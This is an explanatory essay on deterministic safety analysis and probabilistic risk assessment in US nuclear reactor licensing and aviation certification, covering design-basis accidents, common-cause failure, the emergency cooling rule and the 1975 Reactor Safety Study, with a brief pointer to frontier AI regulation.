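# Deterministic and probabilistic safety regulation in nuclear power and aviation, and what they offer frontier AI

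## Two ways to regulate accidents that almost never happen

A rare accident in a nuclear reactor or an airliner can do great harm, and a public authority must approve each design before anyone may operate it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft; other countries have similar bodies. The accident these regulators most want to prevent has usually never happened to the design they are reviewing, and they cannot wait for statistics on it because that would mean waiting for disasters to happen.

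Engineers have two main methods for dealing with such rare accidents. Deterministic safety analysis calculates whether a system survives a specified accident under pessimistic assumptions. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA, also called probabilistic safety assessment) estimates what accidents can happen, how often, and with what consequences. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers and regulators of advanced AI should use both, but warn that current models are too opaque for strong deterministic guarantees.

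### What the authorities have to judge

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium and plutonium atoms in a core of metal rods filled with ceramic fuel pellets. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. According to the U.S. Department of Energy handbook chapter *Decay Heat* (1992), this decay heat starts at roughly 7% of the reactor's power before shutdown. It may drop to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, and after that it falls much more slowly. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) points out that a large plant produces 3 billion watts of heat, so 1% is still 30 million watts.

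The core therefore needs water long after shutdown. That water can drain away through a broken pipe or boil away if the pumps stop, and emergency cooling systems then inject fresh water from a reliable source. *Reactor Core Damage* (Lochbaum 2016), a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, describes what happens when those systems fail too. The water level drops until the top of the core is surrounded by steam. The rising steam carries off enough heat for a while, but eventually the exposed rods, which run below 700°F (about 370°C) at full power, heat up to between 1,500 and 1,800°F (about 800 to 1,000°C). At that temperature the zirconium in the rods reacts with the steam, which adds more heat and produces large amounts of hydrogen. The rods swell and burst. Their metal melts and runs downwards, and later the fuel pellets melt as well. Molten debris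 can burn through the steel vessel that holds the core, and the hydrogen can explode.

How fast this happens depends on how long the reactor has been off. According to UCS's *Reactor Core Cooling*, if cooling fails a week after shutdown, the water takes about 11 hours to boil down to the top of the core. Soon after shutdown, the core produces several times as much decay heat, so operators have far less time.

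The last barrier is the containment, the strong and nearly airtight structure around the reactor. The basic American design rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, require it to withstand the pressure and temperature of any loss-of-coolant accident with some margin. That margin must allow for reactions between hot metal and water when emergency cooling works badly, but not when it fails totally, so the criterion does not cover the sequence that Lochbaum describes. The preface to a French handbook, *Nuclear power reactor core melt accidents* (Jacquemain, 2015), says that designers in the 1960s considered a core melt impossible because of their design margins and duplicated safety systems, and so included nothing to limit the effects of one. It adds that the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 forced a rethink.

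Aviation authorities certify aircraft designs, known as types. The manufacturer has to show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the published airworthiness rules. The authority then issues a type certificate, and every aircraft built afterwards has to match the certified design, so a mistake in that design is repeated in every aircraft. Like a reactor that has just shut down, an airliner in flight cannot simply be switched off when a part breaks. It has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

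### A fixed list of accidents

In a history of its rules, the NRC says it first wrote many of them without numerical estimates of risk. It relied on experience, test results and expert judgment, and asked only what could go wrong and what the consequences would be.

Regulators made a list of what could go wrong. An accident on the list is a design-basis accident, which the NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing what it needs to protect the public. The best-known example is a sudden break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. An accident more severe than those on the list, or different from them, is a beyond-design-basis accident. The NRC acknowledges in *Beyond design-basis accidents* that these are possible, but regulators did not fully consider them in design because they judged them too unlikely. So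 the deterministic method relied on a judgment about probability from the start, although nobody had to write down a number for it.

Suppose a house has a damp basement with two electric pumps in a pit under the floor, and the owner wants to know whether the basement will stay dry. A deterministic analyst picks the accident beforehand, say the heaviest rainstorm in the town's records, made somewhat heavier because the records are short. (American reactor designers must treat floods and earthquakes in much the same way, taking the most severe event on record for the area and adding margin for the limits of the data.) The analyst then assumes that the ground is already soaked and that one pump is broken. The basement passes if the remaining pump keeps up, and otherwise the owner buys bigger pumps. The analyst never works out how often such a storm comes.

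Breaking one pump on paper applies the single-failure criterion, which requires that a safety function still work after any one component fails. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, several failures that result from one occurrence count as a single failure. If both pumps are plugged into the same socket, a dead socket is one failure that stops them both, so the basement fails the test. The owner needs a second pump that is independent of the first.

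The criterion works less well against common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Suppose the two pumps are the same model and the same silt can jam the float switches that turn them on. An analyst who breaks one pump and assumes that the other is healthy will approve the basement. The analyst could count the silt as a single occurrence, but only after thinking of it. The NRC listed the problem among its generic safety concerns as *Item C-13*. The item first covered identical components failing together in near-identical conditions, and later expanded to domino effects and other multiple failures that the single-failure criterion cannot predict. The NRC dealt with it under six other safety issues. The General Design Criteria still list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further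 work.

Partly for this reason, regulators also require defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no one layer has to be perfect. In a reactor the physical layers are the fuel pellets, the metal rods, the vessel with its piping, and the containment. How independent they are depends on the accident. In a meltdown a single cause, the loss of cooling, destroys the pellets and rods, then damages the vessel, and also produces hydrogen that threatens the containment.

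### Adding how often

An analyst who carries out a PRA asks the same questions as before and adds how likely each accident is. The standard formulation comes from two engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. For them, to analyse a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

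R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The basement can flood if both pumps fail during a heavy storm. Suppose a storm heavy enough to need the pumps comes once every two years, and each pump fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in one storm out of 2,500 (50 × 50), and the basement floods about once in 5,000 years. But suppose one in ten of each pump's failures comes from silt that jams both. Silt alone then disables both pumps in one storm out of 500, which floods the basement about once in 1,000 years. That is five times as often as in the first calculation, so the second pump adds much less safety than simple multiplication suggested. Reactor analysts do this arithmetic for thousands of combinations, using diagrams called event trees and fault trees.

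Analysts write the results as powers of ten, so 10⁻⁴ is one in ten thousand. One flood in 5,000 years is 0.0002 a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The usual summary figure for a reactor is its core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. A value of 10⁻⁴ means an average of one such accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The accident could happen in any of those years, and a fleet of 400 such reactors would have one every 25 years on average. Aviation authorities count by the flight hour, and their target for the worst failures is of the order of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so test flights cannot directly confirm that a design meets the target.

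Kaplan and Garrick prefer to define risk as "probability and consequence" rather than the common "probability times consequence", because multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. A leak that costs $1,000 every year and a flood that costs $1 million once in 1,000 years have the same average yearly cost, but only the flood may ruin the owner. So they keep the full list of scenarios, sort it by damage, add up the probabilities starting from the worst, and plot the chance of at least a given amount of damage. They say this curve can be reduced to one number, but that doing so loses a great deal of information. If the curves for two designs cross, neither design is plainly safer.

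The inputs are also uncertain, so Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. Frequency is how often something would happen if the situation were repeated many times, while probability is a degree of belief, given what one knows. Nobody knows the true frequency of a rare accident, so the analyst assigns probabilities to its possible values, and the single risk curve becomes a family of curves. The analyst can use these curves to find, for instance, a frequency that they are 90% confident the true one does not exceed. The spread can be large. If the owner knows only that each pump fails somewhere between one time in 20 and one time in 200, that tenfold uncertainty becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about how often both fail together, even without counting shared causes of failure such as silt.

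A harder objection is that the list of accidents may be incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the first large American PRA of reactors (1975), argued that the real list of possible accidents is infinite while any analysis is finite, and they worried about the accidents nobody had thought of. This doubt is called completeness uncertainty. In the house example, the flood may come from a burst washing-machine hose, which the study of storms and pumps left out.

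Kaplan and Garrick grant the point and add a row to the list, called "other", for everything not yet imagined. They estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far, the one piece of evidence that always exists. If unforeseen accidents arrive at random with a steady frequency φ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). For 1,000 years of reactor operation, that chance is about 1 in 20,000 if the true frequency is 10⁻² a year, 90% if it is 10⁻⁴, and 99.9% if it is 10⁻⁶. A clean record over that time therefore more or less rules out the first frequency but barely distinguishes the other two, although the difference between them is enormous for a reactor. It also doesn't show how bad the unforeseen accident would be, which a triplet must also include.

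They also reply that every alternative to building reactors has the same gap in its own analysis, so the gap alone cannot count against reactors. That is true, but the gaps may differ in size, and the "other" row is likely to matter more for a new technology with a short record than for an old one.

### The methods side by side

| | Deterministic safety analysis | Probabilistic risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
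| What goes in | A fixed list of accidents, pessimistic assumptions, one failed component | A broad range of initiating events, failure rates for equipment and people, shared causes of failure |
| What comes out | Pass or fail for each accident on the list | Frequencies and consequences of many accident scenarios |
| How analysts handle uncertainty | They add margin and choose unfavourable inputs, without stating how unlikely the result is | They put probability distributions on the inputs and carry them through to the result |
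| What they leave out | Accidents off the list, many multiple failures, and how often anything happens | Accidents nobody thought of, and dependencies nobody modelled |

Both industries now use both methods. Touzet and colleagues found the same mixture in cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, with deterministic guarantees against the events a sector will not accept and probabilistic estimates for the wider range of risks. The method that regulators rely on most varies with the decision. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters to complement the deterministic approach and support defence in depth, and it kept existing rules in force until it revised them. Under this approach, called risk-informed regulation, an American reactor still has to meet the deterministic rules, while PRA helps the regulator remove unnecessary conservatism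 or justify a new requirement. Aviation authorities rely more on the numerical target, but they also apply a deterministic rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

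## The large pipe break: design-basis accidents in reactor licensing

The standard example of a design-basis accident is the large-break loss-of-coolant accident, in which the largest pipe in a reactor's cooling system suddenly breaks and water pours out of both broken ends. The water is hot and under high pressure, so much of it flashes into steam as the pressure falls, and the core soon has little to cool it. Losing the water stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps and tanks have to cover the fuel rods with water again before they overheat.

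### From distance to a list of accidents

Regulators did not begin with pipe breaks. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power in the United States and regulated its safety, and at first its advisers relied on distance. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC history of early risk assessment, describes a formula from the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee, which the physicist Edward Teller led. It set the radius of the area around a reactor where nobody should live:

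radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The formula required a 5-mile radius for the 250-megawatt B reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium production site in Washington State. It would require about 17 miles for a modern plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. The committee argued that it knew too little to be less cautious. But the formula was unworkable even at Hanford, where the circles ran past the edge of the site. The committee then asked General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford for the government, for "foolproof" safety devices, but GE never found any.

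A power station near a city could not have 17 empty miles around it, so its safety had to come from its design. To decide which accidents to design against, the AEC used the "maximum credible accident", the original name for the design-basis accident. Designers postulated events that could plausibly damage the fuel and release a lot of radiation, then added whatever equipment the plant needed to cope. Bartel gives the loss of electricity from outside the plant as a credible event and a meteor strike as possible but not credible. Other postulated events include the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a main coolant pump. Robert Budnitz, a nuclear safety scientist whom Bartel quotes, points out that these are events that may start an accident rather than accidents in themselves.

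The large pipe break is a practical test case because it gave regulators an upper limit without an estimate of how likely it was. A bigger hole generally drains the reactor faster, and no pipe can open a bigger hole than a complete break of the largest one. The limit is still a choice, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* defines loss-of-coolant accidents as breaks in pipes, which leaves out a burst reactor vessel.

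Regulators did not expect the pipe to break, either. Criterion 14 of the General Design Criteria (*10 CFR 50 App A*) requires the piping and vessel that hold the cooling water to have an extremely low probability of gross rupture. Following the principle of defence in depth, designers must still assume that the pipe breaks and provide emergency cooling in case the engineers were wrong about it.

### Why the AEC distrusted probabilities

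The natural way to decide which accidents are credible is to estimate how often each would happen. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock 2021), by the NRC's historian, shows that American nuclear experts tried to do this for two decades and kept failing. In 1950 the Reactor Safeguards Committee said it would stop worrying about Hanford if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. In 1953 GE's head of statistics at Hanford described a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, and proposed estimating the probability of each and combining the results. According to Bartel, GE realised within eight months that it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, its failure records did not suit the method, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew the other's field.

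In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and asked for a study of the worst case. The study, Brookhaven National Laboratory's WASH-740, assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and that both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. It found that such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts, put the likelihood at around 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year, and conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the damage figures for years afterwards.

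In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked the AEC to update its estimate of accident consequences. The new estimate was worse because reactors had grown and contained more radioactive material. The AEC also wanted to know how likely such an accident was, and it received two estimates. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, used the small amount of operating data to conclude that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. If the true rate were that high, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. The other estimate combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and gave a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor per year. Wellock notes that even at the pessimistic end of that range, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident.

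The estimates differ by a factor of between 200,000 and 20 trillion. They do not strictly contradict each other, since the contractor's figure was an upper limit. However safe the reactors are, a short operating record cannot prove that accidents happen less than once in that length of time. But the lower figures depended on judgment that nobody could check, and the regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless. The AEC did not publish the update.

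After that, in Wellock's account, the AEC presented its qualitative approach as a strength. Stephen Hanauer, one of its leading technical advisers, gave three reasons for caution about numerical risk estimates. Analysts could not be sure that they had considered every way of failing, that their models matched the failures that would really occur, or that they had good enough data on failure rates. These objections are reasonable, but they also apply in part to the fixed list of credible accidents, which can leave something out too. The list did let the AEC avoid relying on a number that nobody could defend in public. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of its reactor safety work, adds that wide margins made up for the limited data, operating experience and computing power of the time.

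### The China syndrome

The containment backed up the fixed list of accidents, because it was supposed to contain the effects of any accident inside the reactor. In 1966 the AEC's safety advisers, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, were reviewing two large new plants, a GE design at Dresden in Illinois and a Westinghouse design at Indian Point in New York. Experts recognised that if the core of such a large reactor melted, it might have enough energy to melt through the vessel and breach the containment as well. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China.

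If emergency cooling failed, the containment might fail with it. Some of the advisers wanted stronger containments and a greater variety of independent safety systems. GE wanted to focus on emergency cooling, with so many spare pumps and water supplies that designers could assume it would prevent major damage to the core. The containment would then need to handle only accidents without such damage. GE also wanted to replace deterministic rules with a probabilistic analysis of a range of accidents, which it said would show where money bought the most safety. Robert Richards, a GE executive, dismissed the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment and argued that a meltdown was credible only in a natural disaster. Clifford Beck, an AEC technical adviser, replied that GE did not see the value of lines of defence that differ in nature and purpose.

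Beck's point is strong, because ten copies of a pump share their design, their maintenance crew and perhaps their power supply, while a thick wall shares none of these with them. But GE also had a point, because a wall that a molten core can destroy is not an independent defence against one.

The compromise leaned towards GE. The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better emergency cooling. But an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory endorsed making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown was no longer credible, and the AEC moved its research money from studying molten cores to testing emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, considered research on extreme accidents unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

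Wellock traces the change through drafts of the General Design Criteria. The 1965 draft had about two dozen criteria and required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft had 70 and required only a "substantial margin" against failures of emergency cooling. To compensate for expecting less of the containment, the AEC relied more on redundant equipment. The 1965 draft had applied the single-failure criterion only to the reactor's protection system and control rods, but the 1967 draft extended it to many more systems, including electric power, decay heat removal, and the cooling of both core and containment.

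Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge, thought that this changed the whole basis of reactor safety. Until then, he recalled in a passage that Wellock quotes, nuclear experts had counted on containment to prevent any consequences for the public, even in the worst accident. Afterwards safety became, in his words, "'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic'", and experts had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors were still safe.

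Weinberg somewhat overstates how deterministic regulation had been. The AEC had already argued in 1957 that the WASH-740 accident was improbable, and "credible" was always a judgment about likelihood. In 1966, much more came to depend on that judgment. Before then, experts could be wrong about the emergency cooling and still expect the containment to hold. Afterwards, the public's protection against a meltdown depended on machinery starting when needed, and the AEC still had no accepted way to calculate how reliably it would start.

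### Reactors that fail to shut down

Emergency cooling is designed for a reactor that has stopped its chain reaction, so shutting down quickly (a scram) is just as important. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, argued that a scram was much less certain to work than the industry assumed.

Minor upsets that require a shutdown, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to the plant, happen about once a year at each reactor. Epler estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in 1,000 demands. With 1,000 reactors, the country could expect about one upset a year in which the reactor did not shut down. Epler said the industry had done nothing about the China syndrome and had therefore placed the whole burden of protecting the public on the shutdown system.

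GE put the chance at less than 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. The AEC staff put the unreliability of shutdown systems at 10⁻³, about 400 billion times higher. Hanauer called GE's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". All four American reactor manufacturers maintained that the event was not credible. Estimates by experts in the United States, Canada and Britain ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The staff's figure was in the middle of that range, and GE's was far below it.

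Common-cause failure is the most likely explanation for a gap this large. Suppose a shutdown system has five safeguards, any one of which is enough, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 10¹⁵ demands, which is close to GE's figure. If instead one in 100 of each safeguard's failures comes from a defect that all five share, the whole system fails once in 100,000 demands, ten billion times as often. Epler's estimate included shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing fault. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

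The dispute forced the AEC staff to write down a numerical goal for the first time, though only informally. The probability of a major accident should be no more than 10⁻⁶, and that of any single scenario, such as a failed shutdown or a large pipe break, no more than 10⁻⁷. Assuming one upset a year and the staff's own figure for how often shutdowns fail, failed shutdowns would occur about 10,000 times as often as the single-scenario limit allowed, although not every one would melt the core.

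Nobody could have checked the goal against experience. Being 95% confident that an event happens less than once in 10 million reactor-years requires about 30 million reactor-years without it, which would take 1,000 reactors 30,000 years. The NRC settled the dispute by rule 15 years later.

### The emergency cooling rule

The AEC regulated the large pipe break deterministically, by prescribing a calculation. It was under strong pressure to act. Some laboratory tests and computer models suggested that emergency cooling might not always work, although experts disputed the data, and opponents of nuclear power kept raising the matter in licensing hearings. In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on a general rule. Critics accused it of stifling staff who wanted stricter standards, and press reports alleged that it had stopped research that cast doubt on the cooling systems. According to *No Undue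 Risk*, the staff lacked important research results and struggled to write well-supported criteria.

The AEC published the rule, known as 10 CFR 50.46, on 4 January 1974. The assumptions for the calculation are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*. Among other things, the analyst must assume that:

- the reactor has been running continuously at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments
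- decay heat is 1.2 times the standard value for a reactor that has been running forever
- the pipe breaks instantly, and the most damaging single failure has already happened in the emergency cooling equipment
- the zirconium tubes around the fuel, called cladding, react with steam at the rate given by a 1962 equation and never run short of steam
- in a pressurized-water reactor with a break on the inlet side, water that the emergency system injects while steam is still rushing out is lost

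The first two assumptions alone add about 22% to the decay heat. Where it isn't obvious which assumption is worse, the analyst has to try both. For example, the analyst assumes the main coolant pumps are jammed if that produces a hotter core, and spinning freely otherwise. The licensing case also includes loss of outside electricity as a credible event in its own right, which is one reason plants have emergency diesel generators.

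The plant passes if the calculated result meets five criteria. The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The cladding's reaction with steam must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

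A core can pass this test and still be badly damaged. Rods swell and burst at temperatures well below 2,200°F, and the rule specifies how to count oxidation inside a burst tube. The aim is to keep the rods standing, with gaps that water can flow through, because a heap of fragments would be much harder to cool.

The limits led some designers to change their fuel significantly and one utility to close an older plant rather than rebuild it. Experimental confirmation came in the late 1970s and 1980s, when researchers in Idaho simulated various pipe breaks in a purpose-built test reactor. Mark Edward Leyse, a critic of the limits, petitioned the NRC to amend its regulations, citing experiments that had severely damaged whole assemblies of fuel rods. The NRC denied the petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

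Probability has since entered the rule in stages. Since a 1988 amendment, a plant's owner may use a realistic model instead of the Appendix K assumptions if the analyst estimates the uncertainty and shows "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. At its advisers' request, the NRC also asked the public whether the old method should eventually be dropped (Federal Register, 1988). The old method remains available today. Under either method, the analyst still assumes the pipe break, and only the core's response is uncertain.

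The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would go further. Breaks above a certain size, which the NRC estimates have a frequency of about 10⁻⁵ per year, would become beyond-design-basis accidents for plants that choose the new option. Owners would still have to analyse these breaks, but with best estimates instead of pessimistic assumptions. Plant changes that this made possible could add only a "very small" amount of risk, which for existing reactors means an increase in core damage frequency of at most 10⁻⁶ per year. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hopes to have a final rule ready for the commission's review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

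### The accidents below the worst one

The design-basis method assumes that a plant that survives the worst accident on the list will also survive the lesser ones. This is plausible for the amount of water needed, since pumps that can keep up with a severed main pipe can keep up with a leak. The emergency cooling rule doesn't rely entirely on this assumption, and requires calculations for breaks of many sizes and locations to make sure the analyst has found the most severe one.

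But each of those calculations begins with a broken pipe and adds one equipment failure. An accident that begins with a smaller failure can end up worse than the listed one if more things go wrong, for example if two minor faults coincide and an operator then misreads the instruments. According to *No Undue Risk*, the AEC concentrated on dangerous but unlikely accidents caused by hardware failures, and lacked a comprehensive framework for how people operated the plants.

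GE made this criticism during the China syndrome debate, arguing that the AEC's design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident. GE's own statistician had described disasters in much the same way in 1953. The AEC had grounds for suspicion, since GE was also asking for milder containment requirements, and GE's estimate of the odds of a failed shutdown soon proved badly wrong. Still, GE was right about the small mishaps, as a minor leak led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

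## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975: putting probabilities on a meltdown

To find out whether small mishaps were more dangerous than the large pipe break, analysts had to trace many kinds of failure through a plant and estimate how often each would end in a meltdown. The AEC had distrusted such estimates for years, but in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new attempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project when it replaced the AEC as regulator in January 1975, and published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study*, that October. The study, often called WASH-1400 after its document number, took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

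The AEC had political reasons to try again. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740, the AEC refused but promised a new study. The Environmental Protection Agency was also pressing the AEC to justify leaving the most severe accidents out of its environmental impact statements. Even so, Wellock describes considerable unease about the study. Hanauer, who had called GE's figures fake, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, did not want the team to estimate deaths until it had convincing probabilities. Rasmussen won the commissioners over in May 1973 with a rough estimate of 10⁻⁶ for a meltdown with serious health consequences. He had hardly begun the detailed analysis, and his figure matched the one in a million that nuclear experts had already assumed.

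### The Farmer curve

In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer had already proposed regulating accidents by their frequency. He found the choice of design-basis accidents arbitrary and suggested analysing a spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. He drew a curve that set the highest acceptable frequency for each size of release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that escapes in reactor accidents. If an accident fell above the curve, the designer had to make it rarer or make the release smaller.

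Farmer believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones, so he bent his curve. Among large releases, one ten times as big had to be more than ten times as rare.

The curve gave designers a limit, but they still needed a way to work out how often a plant would release a given amount of radioactivity. Rasmussen's team worked on that problem. It set no limit of its own and left "a broader segment of society" to decide how much risk is acceptable.

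### Event trees

The team started from initiating events, the first things to go wrong. Most were either breaks in the cooling system, which the team sorted by size, or transients, conditions that require the reactor to shut down, such as losing electricity from outside the plant. For each important initiating event, the team drew an event tree, a diagram that traces what may follow. Business analysts already used similar diagrams, called decision trees, for choices with uncertain outcomes.

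The main report gives a simplified example that starts with a large pipe break. The analyst lists the things that matter next, in the order they come into play: electric power, emergency cooling, the system that removes radioactivity from the air in the containment, and the containment itself. At each item the tree splits into a branch where the item works and one where it fails, so four splits make 16 sequences. But the other systems cannot run without electricity, so the eight sequences that begin with a power failure collapse into one, and nine remain. To get the frequency of a sequence, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the pipe break by the probability of each failure along the branch. Each probability has to account for what has already failed.

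An appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), contrasts the study's method with licensing, where analysts did not consider the complete failure of a safety system. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability. The event trees for one of the two reactors it studied contained about 130,000 potential accident sequences. The team eliminated most of them because they were physically meaningless or because other sequences with the same outcome were far more likely.

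The trees also treated each system as either working or failed, and the team counted doubtful cases as failures. The team assumed the core would either melt completely or not melt at all, because nobody could reliably calculate a partial melt. These simplifications generally made the plants look less safe than they were, so the team re-examined the most important sequences and tried to remove the excess pessimism.

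### Fault trees and failure data

An event tree needs the probability that each safety system fails, but most of these systems had rarely or never failed as a whole. The team therefore used fault trees, which Bell Laboratories had developed in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it, until it reaches parts with failure records.

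The diagram has two main kinds of junction. At an OR gate, any one of several faults is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. At an AND gate, all the faults must happen together, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the faults are independent. Safety equipment needs alternating current for its motors and direct current for its controls, so an OR gate joins the failures of the two supplies. If each supply fails one time in 1,000, the equipment loses power about two times in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the next level down is an AND gate.

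American commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, too few to supply most of the failure rates, so the team borrowed records from other industries, including coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, where most components work under similar conditions. It raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam. Most rates were uncertain by a factor of 3 or 10 in either direction, and a few by a factor of 30. To see how much this mattered, the team had a computer draw a random value for each rate from its range, calculate the system's failure probability, and repeat the process to get a spread of results.

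The team also included human errors in the trees, such as mistakes in testing and maintenance. These errors often contributed more to a system's failure than broken hardware did.

### A small leak and two pumps

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a small break in the cooling system occurs 10⁻³ times a year, and the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the core covered. The fault tree for each pump has an OR gate over three faults. The motor fails to start in 4 of every 1,000 demands, the pump is out of service for repair in 3, and maintenance workers have left a valve shut in another 3. Each pump therefore fails in 10 of every 1,000 demands, or 10⁻². If the pumps are independent, the frequency of core damage is:

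10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per year

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, for example because the same workers shut both valves during one test and forgot to reopen them. If *p* is the probability that one pump fails and *β* is the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is:

βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 10⁻³ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

Multiplying by the frequency of the break gives about 10⁻⁶ per year, about ten times the earlier figure. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the new figure. A third identical pump would hardly help if the same workers could leave all three valves shut, so the owner has to deal with the shared cause, perhaps by testing the pumps on different days with different workers.

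The arithmetic depends on *β*, and Rasmussen's team was most uncertain about common-cause failures. Where one system's failure disabled others, the team included this in the event tree. It checked whether one operator could make the same mistake on several components, or whether workers serviced them at the same time. It also calculated the largest effect an undiscovered shared cause could have, and re-examined the systems where that effect would noticeably change the answer.

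The last step is a sensible way to search for something unknown, because it directs effort to where a mistake would matter. It cannot find a dependency between systems if the sequence that links them is missing from the tree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report compares predicted and observed failure rates for the two systems with enough operating records, and they agreed to within about a factor of two. That is good agreement, and earlier estimates of this kind had usually been far too low. But only systems that fail fairly often have enough failures to compare, so the check is weaker evidence about the rare combinations that cause meltdowns.

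### From a meltdown to its victims

The trees for each reactor contained roughly 1,000 core-melt sequences, many of which ended in much the same way. For the pressurized-water reactor, the team grouped them into 38 physically different cases, calculated how much radioactivity each would release, and sorted the results into nine release categories. In the worst category, molten fuel falls into water at the bottom of the reactor vessel and causes a steam explosion that breaks open the containment. In a much milder one, the core melts through the containment floor and the soil traps most of the radioactivity.

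The team then combined each release with 90 samples of real weather and with census figures for the directions the wind might blow. It assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, and based their speed on past evacuations in the United States. In total it calculated 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. The team multiplied the three probabilities to get the chance of each outcome, then added these up to produce curves showing how often an accident would kill at least 10 people, 100 people, and so on. Kaplan and Garrick later recommended presenting results in this form.

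### What the study found

The team studied a pressurized-water reactor, Surry 1 in Virginia, and a boiling-water reactor, Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, both about to start operating. The August 1974 draft put the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, and the final report put it at about one in 20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The final figure was 50 times one in a million and, according to Wellock, surprised even Rasmussen. At that rate, a fleet of 100 such reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years on average. No fuel had melted in the operating record, but the record was too short to show whether the estimate was right.

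For Surry, the main contributors were:

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Resulting core melts per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large break (wider than 6 inches) | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Medium break (2 to 6 inches) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small break (½ to 2 inches) | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
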